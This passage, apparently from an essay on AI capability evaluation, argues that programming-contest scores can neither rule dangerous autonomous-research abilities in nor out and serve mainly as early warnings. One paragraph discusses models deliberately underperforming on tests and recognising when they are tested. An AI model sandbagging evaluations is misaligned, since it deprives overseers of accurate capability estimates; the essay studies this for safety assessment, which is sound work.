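Some contest skill is surely necessary, so failing HumanEval would be good evidence that a model is far from any of these thresholds. But this inference fails above quite a low level of skill. Almost all Codeforces participants, who must include many capable engineers, fail the hard problems in *LiveCodeBench Pro*. OpenAI's High level refers to the help of a mid-career research engineer. Every model scored zero on those problems in June 2025, but that was no evidence that the models were below the High level, because most human research engineers would probably have scored zero too.

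The results for small models show the same thing. Qwen3.5 was a better agent than Nemotron-Cascade 2 but did worse on contest problems, so a developer who relied on contest scores could have excused the better agent from further testing.

Measuring a model's full ability is also difficult, because its contest score depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its safety evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low, but a developer who wants to rule out a capability has to fix such omissions first.

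The o1 card shows another way to underestimate a model. It lists o1 at 40.9% on SWE-bench Verified, below the earlier o1-preview at 41.3%. In OpenAI's later paper on competitive programming, o1 was 8.6 points ahead of o1-preview on the same benchmark. Different test set-ups may explain some of the discrepancy. But Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, argues that the card mostly described tests of something other than the model OpenAI released, and that this explained why o1 often seemed no better than its predecessor. Someone who used the card to rule out progress in software engineering would have been judging the wrong model.

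A model could also do badly on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Evidence that a model's capability is limited therefore has to include some reason to think that the model was trying.

Google DeepMind says outsiders might work harder than its own testers to get the most out of a model for dangerous uses such as cyberattacks. But it doesn't expect any other group to try harder than it does to use its models for AI research, so its own experience is good evidence of what they can achieve there. This makes the second condition easier to meet for AI research, but with data on real research rather than contest results.

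Failures on harder tasks don't always set an upper limit on a model's abilities either. *OpenAI o1*, a 2024 discussion of that model, quotes a statement that METR could not confidently put an upper bound on the abilities of the o1 models in the time it had. METR had the same problem in June 2026 when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a separate research task it chose poor measures of success. But METR (2026) concluded that the 38 tasks could not bound the model's abilities and that it would need to build more hard ones. METR used wider evidence to judge that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

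### Ruling a capability in

A high contest score shows that a model has reached a risk threshold only if contest skill is sufficient for autonomous software capability. Nemotron-Cascade 2 has a gold-medal olympiad score but weak results as an agent, so even gold-medal contest skill does not guarantee that capability, however strongly the two correlate in general.

A contest score also adds little when the model is large and general rather than a small specialist. Some large models that win contests may be able to do the research, but the evidence for that is mainly their size, general training and results on other tasks. The evaluators' treatment of Mythos 5.2 fits this view. Its strong result on a contest in actual AI research changed METR's estimate of its abilities but did not settle what it could do.

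Test scores are even harder to use for OpenAI's Critical level, which a model can reach by being a superhuman research scientist. *OpenAI's red line* objects that models are already superhuman at narrow tasks and that the framework gives no criterion for distinguishing them from a superhuman scientist. OpenAI's system beat every human finalist at AtCoder, but that shows superhuman performance only at finding algorithms for fully specified problems. A research scientist also has to decide which problems deserve a month's work. Without a published criterion, a developer under commercial pressure could always classify the latest result as narrow.

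High scores are some evidence against a claim that a model is weak. If a developer argued that its model was safe because it couldn't write complicated programs, a contest win would refute that argument. But safety arguments now concern judgement, reliability and long projects, which contests barely test.

### Contests as an early warning

A test can be useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, even if it can't rule anything in or out. Contest problems have several advantages for this. They cost cents to run and new ones appear all the time, so a developer can test every new version of a model. Thousands of people have attempted them, so the developer can see at once how the model compares with humans. A false alarm also does little harm if it only leads to further tests. In the table, a developer who examined the top-scoring 80% of models more closely would miss only 3 of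 the 100 dangerous ones.

Contest results may also have provided about a year's warning that AI agents would get better at autonomous work. OpenAI's models got a perfect score at the 2025 ICPC finals, and over roughly the next year the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. The advances in reasoning behind the contest results plausibly helped the agents as well.

This is only one case, though, and many things improved in those years. An observer in 2025 could have drawn the same conclusion from mathematics results or from a graph of spending on computing power. The contest result also did not show whether agents would take one year or five to catch up. It is therefore a good reason to prepare better tests but a poor basis for deciding when to apply safeguards.

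The larger problem is that contest scores reach their maximum too early. All of that improvement on freelance work came after the perfect ICPC score, so repeating the contest would not have detected it. By the time AI companies were arguing over whether the pace of research had doubled, every leading model would have exceeded the contest threshold, so screening models with the contest would not have reduced the amount of further testing.

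Harder contests can delay saturation, but organisers write problems for people, and the best humans still beat models in only a few contests. A competition with no maximum score, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, stays useful for longer. Ordinary contests still work for smaller models. Google DeepMind uses general benchmarks and lighter versions of its evaluations to decide whether an updated model needs another full assessment. A contest could be one of those benchmarks, as long as a low score never exempted a model from full assessment when it had improved at agent work.

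Longer engineering tasks are also becoming too easy to test the limits of models' abilities. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, which has made the company less sure of its "low" rating. Kinniment and colleagues write that research abilities are getting harder to measure even as models' time horizons lengthen.

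Measuring the pace of progress avoids the problem of tests having a maximum score, but it gives later warnings, because the research behind a faster trend has already happened by the time the trend appears in benchmark results. Zinner found that Anthropic warned in its first share prospectus, on October 26, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, Anthropic added that such a delay had already occurred.
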